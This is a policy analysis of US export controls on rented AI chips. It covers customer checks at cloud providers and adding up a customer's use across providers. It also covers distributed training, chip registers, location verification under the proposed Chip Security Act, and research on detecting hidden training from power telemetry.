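Checking customers costs small companies more relative to their size. In a 2020 study of 11 American banks, the Government Accountability Office found that complying with anti-money-laundering law took about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest. Cloud providers would probably show a similar pattern. Shared screening services could help the smaller ones, and BIS proposed letting American resellers rely on the customer identification program of the provider whose capacity they resell.

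### Customers who go elsewhere

Several companies warned that customers would leave American cloud providers for foreign ones that asked fewer questions. Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had the same worry. They supported customer identification but advised BIS to delay the proposed rules on monitoring AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching ones.

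Evidence from banking offers some support for this. The economists Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman found in a 2014 study that depositors mostly did not bring their money home when rich countries pressed tax havens into sharing information about account holders. Some moved it to the havens that had signed the fewest agreements.

The remote access rule reduces the problem because it applies to American chips wherever they are. A customer can't escape it by moving from an American-owned data center in Johor to a Malaysian-owned one. But the customer can still move to an operator that is willing to ignore violations, to one with Chinese chips, or to a data center in the United States.

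### Privacy and nationality

To find out which customers are foreign, a provider has to learn something about all of them. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that providers facing large fines would end up verifying Americans as well, and that people would in effect need "a license to use the Internet". BIS had proposed collecting basic data from everyone but verifying only foreigners, which would have reduced the intrusion but not eliminated it. Some people, including journalists and dissidents, have good reasons to rent a server anonymously. Hardly any of them need 760 H100s, so privacy is a strong objection to checking every cloud account but a weak one to checking very large tenants.

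Governments tend to find new uses for personal data that companies collected for another purpose. In November 2026, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, proposed changes to the rules on identifying the owners of banks' business customers. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the proposal would confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work when other risk factors justify it. The law firm warns that later administrations may scrutinize why banks asked and whether the answers helped immigration enforcement. An operator that keeps files on its tenants' engineers could face similar demands from more than one government.

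The headquarters test does not treat people differently because of their citizenship, but an operator in a hurry might still flag every company whose director has a Chinese name. In Singapore, where about three-quarters of residents are ethnically Chinese, this would be useless as well as unfair. It would be better to check where a company's managers work and who can give them orders, and to apply the same check to German-owned customers.

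Many banks have dropped whole groups of customers because checking them cost more than the banks earned from them. In 2015 a California bank that handled most money transfers from the United States to Somalia closed the transfer companies' accounts, which hurt families who had done nothing wrong. Operators could likewise refuse to rent chips to a Singapore startup founded by Chinese emigrants if suppliers and lenders make them nervous enough. BIS could reduce that risk by stating which documents are normally enough to clear a customer.

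### Would the checks work?

*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the proposal's aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but called its solutions ineffective. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security had concluded in 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers.

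That conclusion applies only partly to AI chips. A hacker may need one cheap server for an afternoon and can pay with a stolen card, while someone training a large model has to deal with the operator for weeks. But a large Chinese company, unlike most hackers, can afford lawyers, real offices and a genuine local business as cover.

Banks have a discouraging record. Europol reported in 2017 that only about a tenth of the suspicious transaction reports in the European Union led to further investigation. Ronald Pol, who studies anti-money-laundering policy, estimated in 2020 that the policy affected less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and that compliance cost more than a hundred times the money recovered. Estimates of criminal money are very rough, and Pol's figures cover the whole anti-money-laundering system. They also leave out criminals whom the checks deterred from using a bank.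 Still, the evidence suggests that a government should not judge a KYC scheme by how many forms companies fill in.

TD Bank is an example of a company that kept customer records but did little checking. In 2024 its American business pleaded guilty to failures in its anti-money-laundering program. One network had moved more than $470 million through the bank, much of it as cash paid into accounts in other people's names, and had given employees gift cards worth over $57,000. The bank had names on file for those accounts, and its staff could see the same people bringing in bags of cash, but it kept accepting the money.

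Repeating the same questions does little to fix this. FinCEN's 2026 proposal would stop requiring banks to collect ownership information again whenever an existing business customer opens another account, and WilmerHale agrees that collecting it again has little value. For cloud operators, though, a new order can matter a great deal. If the Singapore company goes from 700 H100s to 1,000, the operator needs to find out whether the owner has changed, who will use the extra chips, and why the customer suddenly wants them, but it doesn't need another copy of the certificate of incorporation.

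## Adding up one customer's use across several providers

The Johor operator would notice if the Singapore company wanted to go from 700 H100s to 1,000, but probably not if it rented the other 300 from a competitor in Jakarta. An operator's records cover only its own accounts, and competitors have no duty to share theirs. Contracts often require confidentiality, and swapping customer lists may breach competition law. The company can also sign each contract through a different subsidiary, so even operators that compared lists might find no name in common.

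Usually only the customer knows its total use across providers. The chip maker can't work it out, because it knows which chips it sold but not who rents them. BIS learns about a customer only if somebody reports it or applies for a license.

### Capacity, consumption and training computation

A customer's total across providers can measure capacity, consumption or training computation. Capacity is how fast the customer's chips could compute at one moment, which TPP measures. Consumption is how much computing the customer uses over a period, for example in chip-hours. Training computation is the number of operations used to train one model.

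Suppose the Singapore company, which has a parent in Shanghai, rents 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators for a year. For the first 90 days it trains one model on all of them at 40 percent utilization, and after that it uses them to run a chatbot. Leaving aside any losses from training across five sites, the figures are:

| Measure | At one operator | At all five | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
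| Capacity | 11.1 million TPP | 55.4 million TPP | License threshold: 12 million TPP |
| Consumption in a year | 6.1 million chip-hours | 30.7 million chip-hours | Training DeepSeek-V3: 2.8 million chip-hours |
| Training computation | 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations | 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations | EU AI Act threshold: 10²⁵ operations |

If the company kept the chips for only a week, its capacity would be the same, but its consumption would fall to 588,000 chip-hours, about a fifth of what training DeepSeek-V3 took. If it ran the chatbot all year, its capacity and consumption would match the table, and its training computation would be zero. If it trained a separate model at each site, no model would come near the European threshold.

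Laws about AI models generally set their thresholds by training computation. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), while California's SB 53 imposes transparency and incident-reporting duties above 10²⁶, with penalties of up to $1 million. Under both laws, the developer has to add up its own computing across all the clouds it used. That can work for a company that sells a model under its own name, but it does little to catch a customer that wants to hide. An operator that rents out whole machines can't calculate the total instead, because it doesn't know which jobs belong to the same model.

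Operators could easily count consumption, since most of them bill by the hour. A yearly limit in chip-hours would cover a customer that spends five years just below the capacity that requires a license. But a customer would pass such a limit partway through its contract, whereas an operator knows the customer's capacity when they sign. This is a good practical reason to regulate capacity, even though a capacity threshold doesn't account for how long a customer uses the chips.

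A government also has to decide whose chips to add together. For companies with universal approval, the AI Diffusion Rule counted every advanced chip that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, according to the text at CustomsMobile. This would have added up chips across many sites by owner, so the Singapore company, which owns no chips, would have had a total of zero.

### Would anyone need a license?

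The remote access rule counts computing power by data center. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the new control as covering chips for any data center that will give a restricted company large amounts of computing power, whether directly or through someone else. Each of the five data centers provides 11.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold, so apparently nobody needs a license under section 744.24, even if the operators know about one another. The section doesn't restrict what any single data center is providing. The customer has no duty either, since the requirement falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips.

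The answer changes if the sites are linked, or if two contracts turn out to concern the same site:

| Arrangement | TPP that counts | License under section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s at each of five separate sites | 11.1 million at each | No |
| The same, but the operators pool the sites in one system | 55.4 million | Yes |
| The same, but only the customer connects the sites | Disputed | Unclear |
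| A reseller rents 700 at each site and passes them all to the customer | 11.1 million at each | No, unless the reseller's system links the sites |
| The customer rents 700 in Johor directly and 300 there through a reseller | 15.8 million | Yes |

Companies already sell pooled sites. In October 2026, the cloud company WhiteFibre began offering two data centers 83 kilometers apart as "one logical cluster", joined by dedicated optical fiber (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). If those data centers were abroad, they would be a clear case of linked sites. They are farther apart than Johor Bahru and Batam.

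It is less clear whether the sites count together if the customer connects them itself. Morrison Foerster notes that the links between facilities can be digital, and a customer that trains one model at five sites has to keep five copies of it synchronized, which resembles replicating data "as a unified whole". But the definition describes facilities, and five competing data centers don't obviously become one facility because a tenant sends files between them. BIS's purpose favors counting them together, though each operator could fairly object that it had no way of knowing about the other four. BIS could settle this in a final rule by stating whether a customer's own connections count.

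In the last row of the table, the operator is supposed to calculate the customer's total use, but the reseller hides part of it. The operator sees a customer with 700 chips and an unrelated reseller with 300. If it has asked the reseller who its clients are, it knows that it needs a license. BIS can argue that an operator that deliberately didn't ask was willfully avoiding the answer.

### Training one model at distant sites

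Splitting a contract among five operators is much more useful to a customer if the five sites can train one model together. This is difficult in ordinary training because the chips exchange results after every step. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, explains that no step can finish until every chip has finished, so one slow machine delays the rest. Developers therefore prefer identical chips in one place, connected by very fast links.

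Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes. This can reduce communication between sites by a factor of up to 500, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). The title refers to two ways of organizing the work. In distributed training, one company coordinates several sites, as the Singapore company would. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though the distances between their data centers are not public. In decentralized training, many contributors supply chips and no single company is in charge.

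The best public evidence comes from projects that used ordinary internet connections. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, compare their own model with two earlier projects and with Llama 2, which Meta trained in the usual way in 2023:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Connection | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Internet | 32.7 |
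| Consilience (first run) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Internet | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Internet | 67.1 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | Data center | 65.6 |

MMLU is a test of general knowledge with four possible answers to each question, so Consilience did no better than guessing. Covenant-72B did slightly better than Llama 2 on MMLU but worse on some other tests, including one of common-sense reasoning, where it scored 80.6 to Llama 2's 84.3. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a controlled comparison, because the models learned from different data. But it does show that a team can now train a reasonably good model of this size over slow connections.

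Each contributor to Covenant-72B needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and could join or leave at any time. Each group of chips trained for 30 steps and then shared an update that the software had compressed by a factor of more than 146. According to Rahman, the chips spent 94.5 percent of their time computing, so they lost little time waiting for the network. Unreliable participation seems to have been a bigger problem, since too few contributors turned up and the team had to lengthen its training schedule.

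Researchers are still improving these methods. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a public run in 2025 that divided a single model of 7.5 billion parameters among participants, so that no one machine had to hold all of it. The copies also drift apart between exchanges, and the drift tends to worsen as the number of copies grows. *SPICE* (November 2026) reduces the loss by having each participant exchange fewer numbers with more of the others.

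Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, a seventh of what DeepSeek used for V3 and about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. So nobody has publicly shown that the largest models can be trained over slow connections. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes from a simulation that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold using sites below every proposed reporting limit, though at much greater cost.

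A limit per site therefore makes a large training run more expensive and awkward without strictly capping its size. The limit gives more protection against larger runs. The Singapore company's 3,500 H100s could do more than three times DeepSeek-V3's training in 90 days if splitting them across sites caused no loss of efficiency. To match Grok 4 in the same time, the company would need more than 160,000 H100s, or about 230 contracts for 700 chips each. Five operators could easily fail to notice that they share a customer, but 230 would be much less likely to miss it. Kryś and colleagues also point out that methods for training across sites change how developers can use chips but not how many they need, so controls on chip sales still matter.

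Decentralized projects fit the remote access rule even less well. If a Malaysian tenant in Johor contributed chips to a public project with participants in many countries, it would be hard to say which company was receiving the computing power. Anyone could download the finished model, including a company in Shanghai that had contributed nothing.

### Resellers and marketplaces

When a customer resells computing power, the operator can misjudge how much both the customer and the buyer use. Suppose a Singapore-owned tenant rents 700 H100s in Johor and sublets 400 of them to a company in Shanghai. The operator records 700 chips for the tenant, which uses 300, and none for the Shanghai company, which uses 400. If the Shanghai company rents another 400 in the same building under its own name, its 800 chips total 12.7 million TPP and the operator needs a license, but the operator has recorded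 only half of them.

Each resale puts another party between the operator and the user. A broker may buy capacity from several operators and sell it under its own brand. On a computing marketplace, owners list spare machines and strangers rent them, sometimes for a few hours. The marketplace may have good records of accounts and payments, but a machine's owner often sees only that somebody has rented it. Short rentals make a customer's total use even harder to add up, because the customer can switch owners every week.

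Covenant-72B was trained through something close to an anonymous marketplace. Contributors earned rewards through a blockchain, and software scored them by how much their updates improved the model. Lidin and colleagues needed to detect contributors who copied others' work or sent useless updates, but they didn't need anyone's name to do so. However, the contributors exchanged updates through storage provided by Cloudflare, a large American internet company. Even a project that anyone can join may therefore depend on a company that a regulator can find.

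An intermediary can also be very large, as Megaspeed shows. A regulator with Megaspeed's customer list would have seen far more of the Chinese rental market than one with the lists of a dozen small operators. Regulators lose sight of a reseller's customers only if nobody requires the reseller to report.

### The banking rules on split deposits

American banks have dealt with the same problem for decades. They must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers began splitting their deposits into smaller ones. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report. If someone deposits $9,000 in cash at each of five banks, none of the banks has to file this report, but the depositor commits a crime if the purpose was to avoid the report, even if the money was legally obtained.

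Kryś and colleagues call the equivalent practice "compute structuring", and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also compares it with money laundering. Cloud law has no close counterpart to the 1986 crime. The EAR do prohibit transactions intended to evade them, but a customer with five contracts could reply that BIS set its threshold per data center and that the customer never exceeded it, so if BIS wants to treat splitting as evasion, it should say so in advance.

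Since 2001, American law has also let banks share information with each other about suspected money laundering and protected them from lawsuits for doing so. In April 2024, Singapore's central bank launched COSMIC, a platform on which six large banks can exchange information about customers who show several warning signs. A similar arrangement for cloud providers could let the Johor operator ask the one in Jakarta whether it has the same customer.

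The banking rules have caught many people they were not aimed at. In a 2017 audit, a US Treasury inspector general reviewed cases in which tax investigators had seized money for structuring, and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine in ten of them. Small shops may make small deposits for ordinary reasons. Companies likewise rent from several cloud providers to get lower prices, to avoid depending on one supplier, or because no single supplier has enough chips. Several contracts just below the threshold should prompt questions, but they do not prove evasion.

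### Reporting to one authority

A regulator could begin by requiring operators to ask each customer how much computing power it rents elsewhere, since the customer knows its own total. The customer would declare the amount and promise to update it. A dishonest customer would lie, but prosecutors could then bring charges over the lie, as they did in Singapore over false statements to server makers.

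Central reporting would not depend on the customer's word. Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme and BIS's unfinished 2024 proposal both included some reports to the government. The reporting threshold has to be far below the licensing threshold to catch customers who split their contracts across providers. If operators reported every customer with more than 1.2 million TPP, or about 76 H100s, the Singapore company would appear in five reports. It would need at least 47 contracts to rent 3,500 chips without appearing in any report.

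Such a system would expose who is building large models and how quickly, which would be valuable information to competitors. It would also give one government a list of other countries' cloud customers. Parts of it exist already. The five-country license requirement includes monthly reports for US-headquartered companies, as Stan notes, but these cover chip shipments, not the people who rent the chips. BIS could ask other operators in the five countries for a customer list whenever they need a license for new chips. That would cover all five operators if they were in Malaysia and still adding chips, but would miss any in Japan.

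Adding up a customer's use would be easier with fewer operators. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of US technology controls, describes a scenario in which the United States steers Chinese customers toward the largest American clouds, which could report to a single authority. But in that scenario, the US lead over China in computing power falls from seven times in 2027 to three or five times by 2030.

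### Registers of chips and clusters

According to Rahman, Fist and Grunewald proposed a chip register in 2023 that would require owners to report acquiring, transferring or scrapping a chip. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would instead register clusters equivalent to 16 or more H100s. Rahman recommends that the threshold for clusters be based on memory as well as speed, because a limit on speed alone leaves developers free to choose slower chips with more memory.

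A register would be a good way to find missing chips, but by itself it would do little about the Singapore company, because all 3,500 chips would correctly appear under the five operators' names. It would be more useful alongside customer reports. If an operator has 4,000 registered chips and reports customers for 3,000, an inspector can ask who is using the rest.

No country has a complete public register of AI chips. Creating an international one would require persuading governments to reveal where their most valuable data centers are, information that thieves and hostile armies would find useful. Biden's 2023 order required American companies to report very large clusters, but it lasted only until January 2025.

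*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also cites a more basic objection by the scholar Mueller, who regards AI computing as "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require controlling all such systems, which is unrealistic. The objection is persuasive for ordinary computers but much less so for chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each and come from a few companies. It will become more persuasive if cheap, widely owned chips can do the same work.

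### Shared identifiers and private matching

Reports from five operators are useful only if someone can tell that they concern the same customer. Financial regulators had this problem in 2008, when Lehman Brothers collapsed and they could not quickly add up what its many subsidiaries owed. With the backing of the G20 governments, they created the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that identifies a company or other organization. More than two million organizations have one, and since 2018 European investment firms have generally been unable to trade for a client without one.

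Governments could require the same code for large cloud contracts, though none requires it for renting AI chips. The requirement would disclose little new information, because the register is already public, and it would identify a company that signed all five contracts in its own name. It could also link subsidiaries to their parents, which companies are supposed to report. But "parent" here means the company that consolidates the accounts, and a customer that hides its owner from an operator could hide it from the register too.

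Operators can use cryptography to match records without handing over their whole customer lists. In one method, called private set intersection, each operator scrambles its customers' codes with a secret key and sends them to the other, which scrambles them again with its own key. The order of scrambling does not matter, so a customer on both lists ends up with the same scrambled code, while the other names stay hidden. A related method adds up numbers attached to the matching entries, such as each customer's TPP. It works on real business data, since Google developed a tool for it partly to measure whether advertisements led to sales, and released the tool for free in 2019.

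Scrambling the names in a standard way would not keep them secret, because anybody could scramble every name in Singapore's public company register and look for matches. The operators would also have to agree who learns the result, because BIS cannot use a total of 55 million TPP if nobody knows which customer it belongs to. Private matching has the same weakness as a shared identifier. If the Singapore company signs contracts through five shell companies, the operators will compare five different codes and find no matches to add up.

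## What can be verified about where chips are and what they run

Rented chips take up space, draw electricity and send data regardless of whose name is on the contract. To get or keep a license, an operator might have to use this evidence to show that its chips are where it says they are, that the approved customer is using them, and that the customer is doing a permitted kind of work. Proving one of these claims does little to prove the others. For example, all 4,000 of the Johor operator's H100s could be in their racks while engineers in Shanghai use 1,000 of them, and an approved customer that promised to rank products for a shopping site could train a language model instead.

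### Inspections and serial numbers

The simplest way to check where chips are is to visit the site. An inspector picks serial numbers from the supplier's delivery records and asks to see those servers. Picking from the servers in the racks would miss any that the operator no longer has.

The inspector doesn't need to see everything. At eight chips per server, the operator's 4,000 H100s fill 500 servers. If 50 of them have gone missing and the inspector asks for 30 at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

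1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 percent.

If only five servers are missing, the chance of detecting the loss is about 26 percent. Sampling therefore works well for exposing large-scale diversion but will often miss the theft of a few servers.

Somebody can move a serial-number label to another machine or leave it on an empty case, so the inspector should also switch the server on and read the identity stored in its chips. Inspections should also come as a surprise, because an operator with a month's warning could borrow servers to replace missing ones. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a post on a bill to verify chips' locations, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill's inspections are "periodic" and should instead be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections.

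Between visits, electricity use provides a rough check on whether the chips are still there. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the operator's 4,000 H100s draw up to 5.6 megawatts. Removing 1,000 would cut that by a quarter, but losing a customer could cause the same drop.

### Timing a signal

A delay-based check uses the speed of light. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that only that chip holds and sends it back, and the landmark server measures how long this took. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and they have to go both ways, so

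maximum distance = 200 × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away.

A chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds could be in Johor or in Jakarta, about 900 kilometers away. It couldn't be in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, at about 2,000 kilometers, or in Shanghai, at about 3,800. The reply therefore doesn't show which Southeast Asian data center holds the chip, but it does rule out the Chinese locations, which matters most for detecting diversion.

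A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a location query but can't make the signal travel faster than light. If a relay in Johor forwarded the query to a chip in Shanghai, the reply would take at least 38 milliseconds. To avoid this delay, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a small device in Johor, so the check is only as secure as the key.

Real replies are slower than the physical minimum because cables take detours, network equipment is busy and signing takes time. Every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the circle's radius. If these delays add up to 8 milliseconds, a chip 30 kilometers from the landmark can only be placed within about 830 kilometers of it. That is enough to rule out China for a chip in Johor, but not for one in Hanoi, which is only about 150 kilometers from the Chinese border. In Hanoi, the reply would have to arrive within 1.5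 milliseconds. More landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip has to be inside every circle.

### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced optional software that would let data center operators monitor their chips' performance, temperature and power use. The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, is generally available. According to NVIDIA, a program on each server sends readings to a cloud service, which keeps an inventory and cryptographically checks the chips' integrity.

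The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, relaying a Reuters report, reports that the software can also estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The software uses the chips' confidential computing functions, and Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* says the location estimates are about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation, and that Nvidia had not formally confirmed the location function at the time.

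That precision would be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. But installing the software is optional, and a smuggler will not install it. It is mainly useful to an honest operator that wants to reassure its supplier or BIS.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to secure AI chips with a "chip security mechanism" that helps detect diversion. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists four kinds:

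- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the chips' approved destination
- periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips
- location checks through a trusted landmark server
- other mechanisms that the Commerce Secretary approves

Commerce could choose any one of these mechanisms, as Rehman points out, though news reports often describe the bill as requiring electronic tracking. Under the July 2025 draft, an American cloud company in Johor could certify its own chips, while its Malaysian competitor would need inspections or signals.

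The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. It would apply to chips that are exported, reexported or transferred abroad, so the Johor operator's H100s from 2024 would apparently be exempt while they stay where they are. But BIS treats taking on a large Chinese-owned customer as a transfer, and on that reading such a customer could bring old chips under the act.

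The bill's prospects improved in the second half of 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that the Senate's annual defense bill would include it. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of chip bills on December 3. The negotiated text of the defense bill came out on December 8. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days. RASA is not one of the three bills named in that title. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that, as of December 9, the text still had to go through the House Rules Committee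 and final votes in both chambers.

### Objections to tracking chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Dorsey's Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), adds that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. Together with Nvidia's own software, this makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though a demonstration doesn't show that a method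 will withstand smugglers.

A better objection is that a chip will not reply if it is broken, in storage or cut off from the internet for security reasons. If 1 percent of the operator's 4,000 chips are out of service, 40 will not reply on an average day, even though none has moved. A regulator would have to decide how long a chip can go without replying before the operator must explain, and then send somebody to look.

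The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that location checks don't enable government surveillance. That is plausible if the software only checks location, since the messages need to contain only a random number and a signature, though they still reveal when each chip is on. If the software also sends performance data to Nvidia, a Malaysian operator using it gives an American company a detailed view of its business.

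Foreign buyers also worry about security. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20. When Nvidia announced its monitoring software, it told CNBC, "There is no kill switch", according to Vietnam Star. Checking a chip's location doesn't require the ability to disable it. A buyer might still fear that a later update will add that ability, but buyers of chips that run only Nvidia's signed firmware already have to trust Nvidia on this.

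The CAIS Action Fund also argues that location checks would let BIS approve more exports, because it could concentrate on the chips that go missing. BIS requires a license for AI chips going to Malaysian-owned companies, such as the Johor operator, because the chips might be diverted. Regular checks confirming that the chips are still in Johor would weaken the reason for that requirement. They would not address BIS's other concern, that a Chinese company might be renting the chips.

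### Identifying the user

The signal-timing method is much less effective for locating people than chips. If the engineers in Shanghai log in through a relay in Singapore, the operator measures only the distance to the relay. A chip's secret key is also hard to extract, whereas anyone who has an engineer's password or security key can use it.

Requiring a physical security key and a list of named engineers would prevent a customer from casually sharing passwords, but it would not expose a customer that deliberately lends its access to a parent company. To detect that, the operator needs evidence about ownership, payments and who asks for support, which measuring the chips cannot provide.

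### What a cloud provider can see

Even when it rents out whole machines, an operator normally knows:

- how many chips the customer has, which models they are, and for how long
- how much electricity the servers use, minute by minute if it has suitable meters
- how much data goes in and out, and to which internet addresses
- what the customer pays, and from which account

An infrastructure operator normally does not see a customer's code or data, or the model the customer is training or running. The chips produce readings of their own activity, such as temperature and memory use, but software usually collects these through the server's operating system. A customer that rents a whole machine controls that system and could send the operator false readings.

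Confidential computing further limits what operators can see. It encrypts a virtual machine's memory and the data traveling between the main processor and the AI chip, so that even the operator's administrators can't read them. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this protection, but it leaves the operator able to see little more than the customer's bill, electricity use and volume of traffic.

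The same technology also lets hardware produce a signed statement of what software it has loaded, which a customer can check before entrusting its data to the machine. This process is called remote attestation. An operator could in principle show BIS such a statement as proof that a server started with an approved program. But if that program is a general tool such as PyTorch, the statement proves very little, because the customer can use PyTorch to build almost any model.

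### Detecting training from power and other signals

Training repeats a cycle in which the chips process some examples, calculate how the model should change, and update it. During inference, when a finished model answers questions, the chips skip the last two steps. Training therefore takes about three times as much computation for the same amount of text, and its cycle shows up in the chips' power use.

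Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a program could recognize AI training from nine readings from Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. The runs covered language and image models, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

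Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single H200 instead of relying on the chip's own readings. They recorded the current ten million times a second while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used simulated data to study whether one meter on a whole data center's power supply would be enough to detect AI training.

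Those three methods look for signs of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the work that an operator had declared, here inference and idling, and used a program to flag anything else. The recordings again came from one H200 running a small language model.

| Study | Undisguised work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2 percent classified correctly | 43 to 87 percent detected in the hardest cases |
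| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97 percent correct, on models new to the program | 48 to 88 percent in the hardest case, or at least 98 percent with an added test |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96 percent of training detected within five minutes | As little as 27 percent within five minutes, but at least 87 percent over a day |
| Kimpson | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden episodes |

Detection was hardest when the customer mixed a little training into a lot of ordinary use, or knew exactly how the detection program worked. The program did much better once it had examples of a particular disguise, so a regulator would have to keep updating it.

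Hiding a training run also takes extra computing power. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a customer with 1,000 chips would train about as fast as one with 310 to 720. In small-scale tests of the disguise that best hid training from the building's meter, Kimpson and colleagues found that a model needed 93 to 267 percent more computation to learn as much. Even a detector that misses some training can therefore make a secret training run much more expensive.

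Large jobs are also harder to disguise than small ones. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several chips, partly because the chips have to exchange data. But their largest machines had eight chips, and nobody has shown the same result with 1,000.

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when chips are monitored continuously. Rahman and Tajdari's program misclassified about 3 percent of 30-second periods of other work as training. There are 2,880 such periods in a day, so a chip doing permitted work would produce about 88 false alarms. Kimpson reduced false alarms by requiring several suspicious readings close together. Even so, one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 2,700 a day for 1,000 chips, though chips working on the same job would often raise them together. An operator would have to combine readings across chips and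 hours before accusing anyone.

Each method also needs data that the suspect can't falsify. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer does not control the server's operating system, but customers who rent whole machines in Johor do. If BIS distrusts the operator too, it needs its own meter or chips whose readings nobody can alter. An operator can defeat Kimpson's method by training a model while the inspector records its "permitted" work, because the program then learns to ignore training and raises no alarm.

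Even a perfect training detector would settle few questions under the remote access rule, because Section 744.24 counts the computing power supplied to Chinese companies whether they use it to train models or to run them. A detector would be more useful for agreements that limit training itself, though *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they converge.

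### The exemption for recommender systems

An operator relying on the rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems has to tell recommenders from other kinds of models. The exemption allows an online shop to train and run a recommender, but a Chinese company above the threshold can't train or run a chatbot.

There is less research on telling types of inference apart. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system called WAVE that did this with 87 to 93 percent accuracy by using much more detailed readings. But collecting those readings added 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, so a job that normally takes an hour would take 13 to 54 hours. None of the four detection studies reports testing whether recommenders can be distinguished from language models.

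Older recommender systems might be fairly easy to recognize. They spend much of their time looking up stored numbers for each user and product in very large tables, which puts more strain on memory than on the chip's calculating units. A language model relies more on long series of multiplications. But newer recommenders, such as the one Meta's researchers described in 2024, are built much like language models. A detector trained on the older kind might flag a legal new recommender, or might miss a chatbot if the detector's operator loosened its settings to avoid such false alarms.

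Kimpson's method is the closest match, because it compares a customer's work with a recording of what the customer declared. Suppose the Singapore company rents 1,000 H100s for its Shanghai parent's shopping site. An inspector could examine the code, watch the recommender run, record its power use, and later question any large departure from that recording. But the site will be busier during sales and quieter on some nights, and its engineers may change the model every week. In Kimpson's tests, the program raised an alarm almost constantly when the recording left out idling, the simplest kind of permitted work. Someone would have to recheck the code and make a new recording after each major change.

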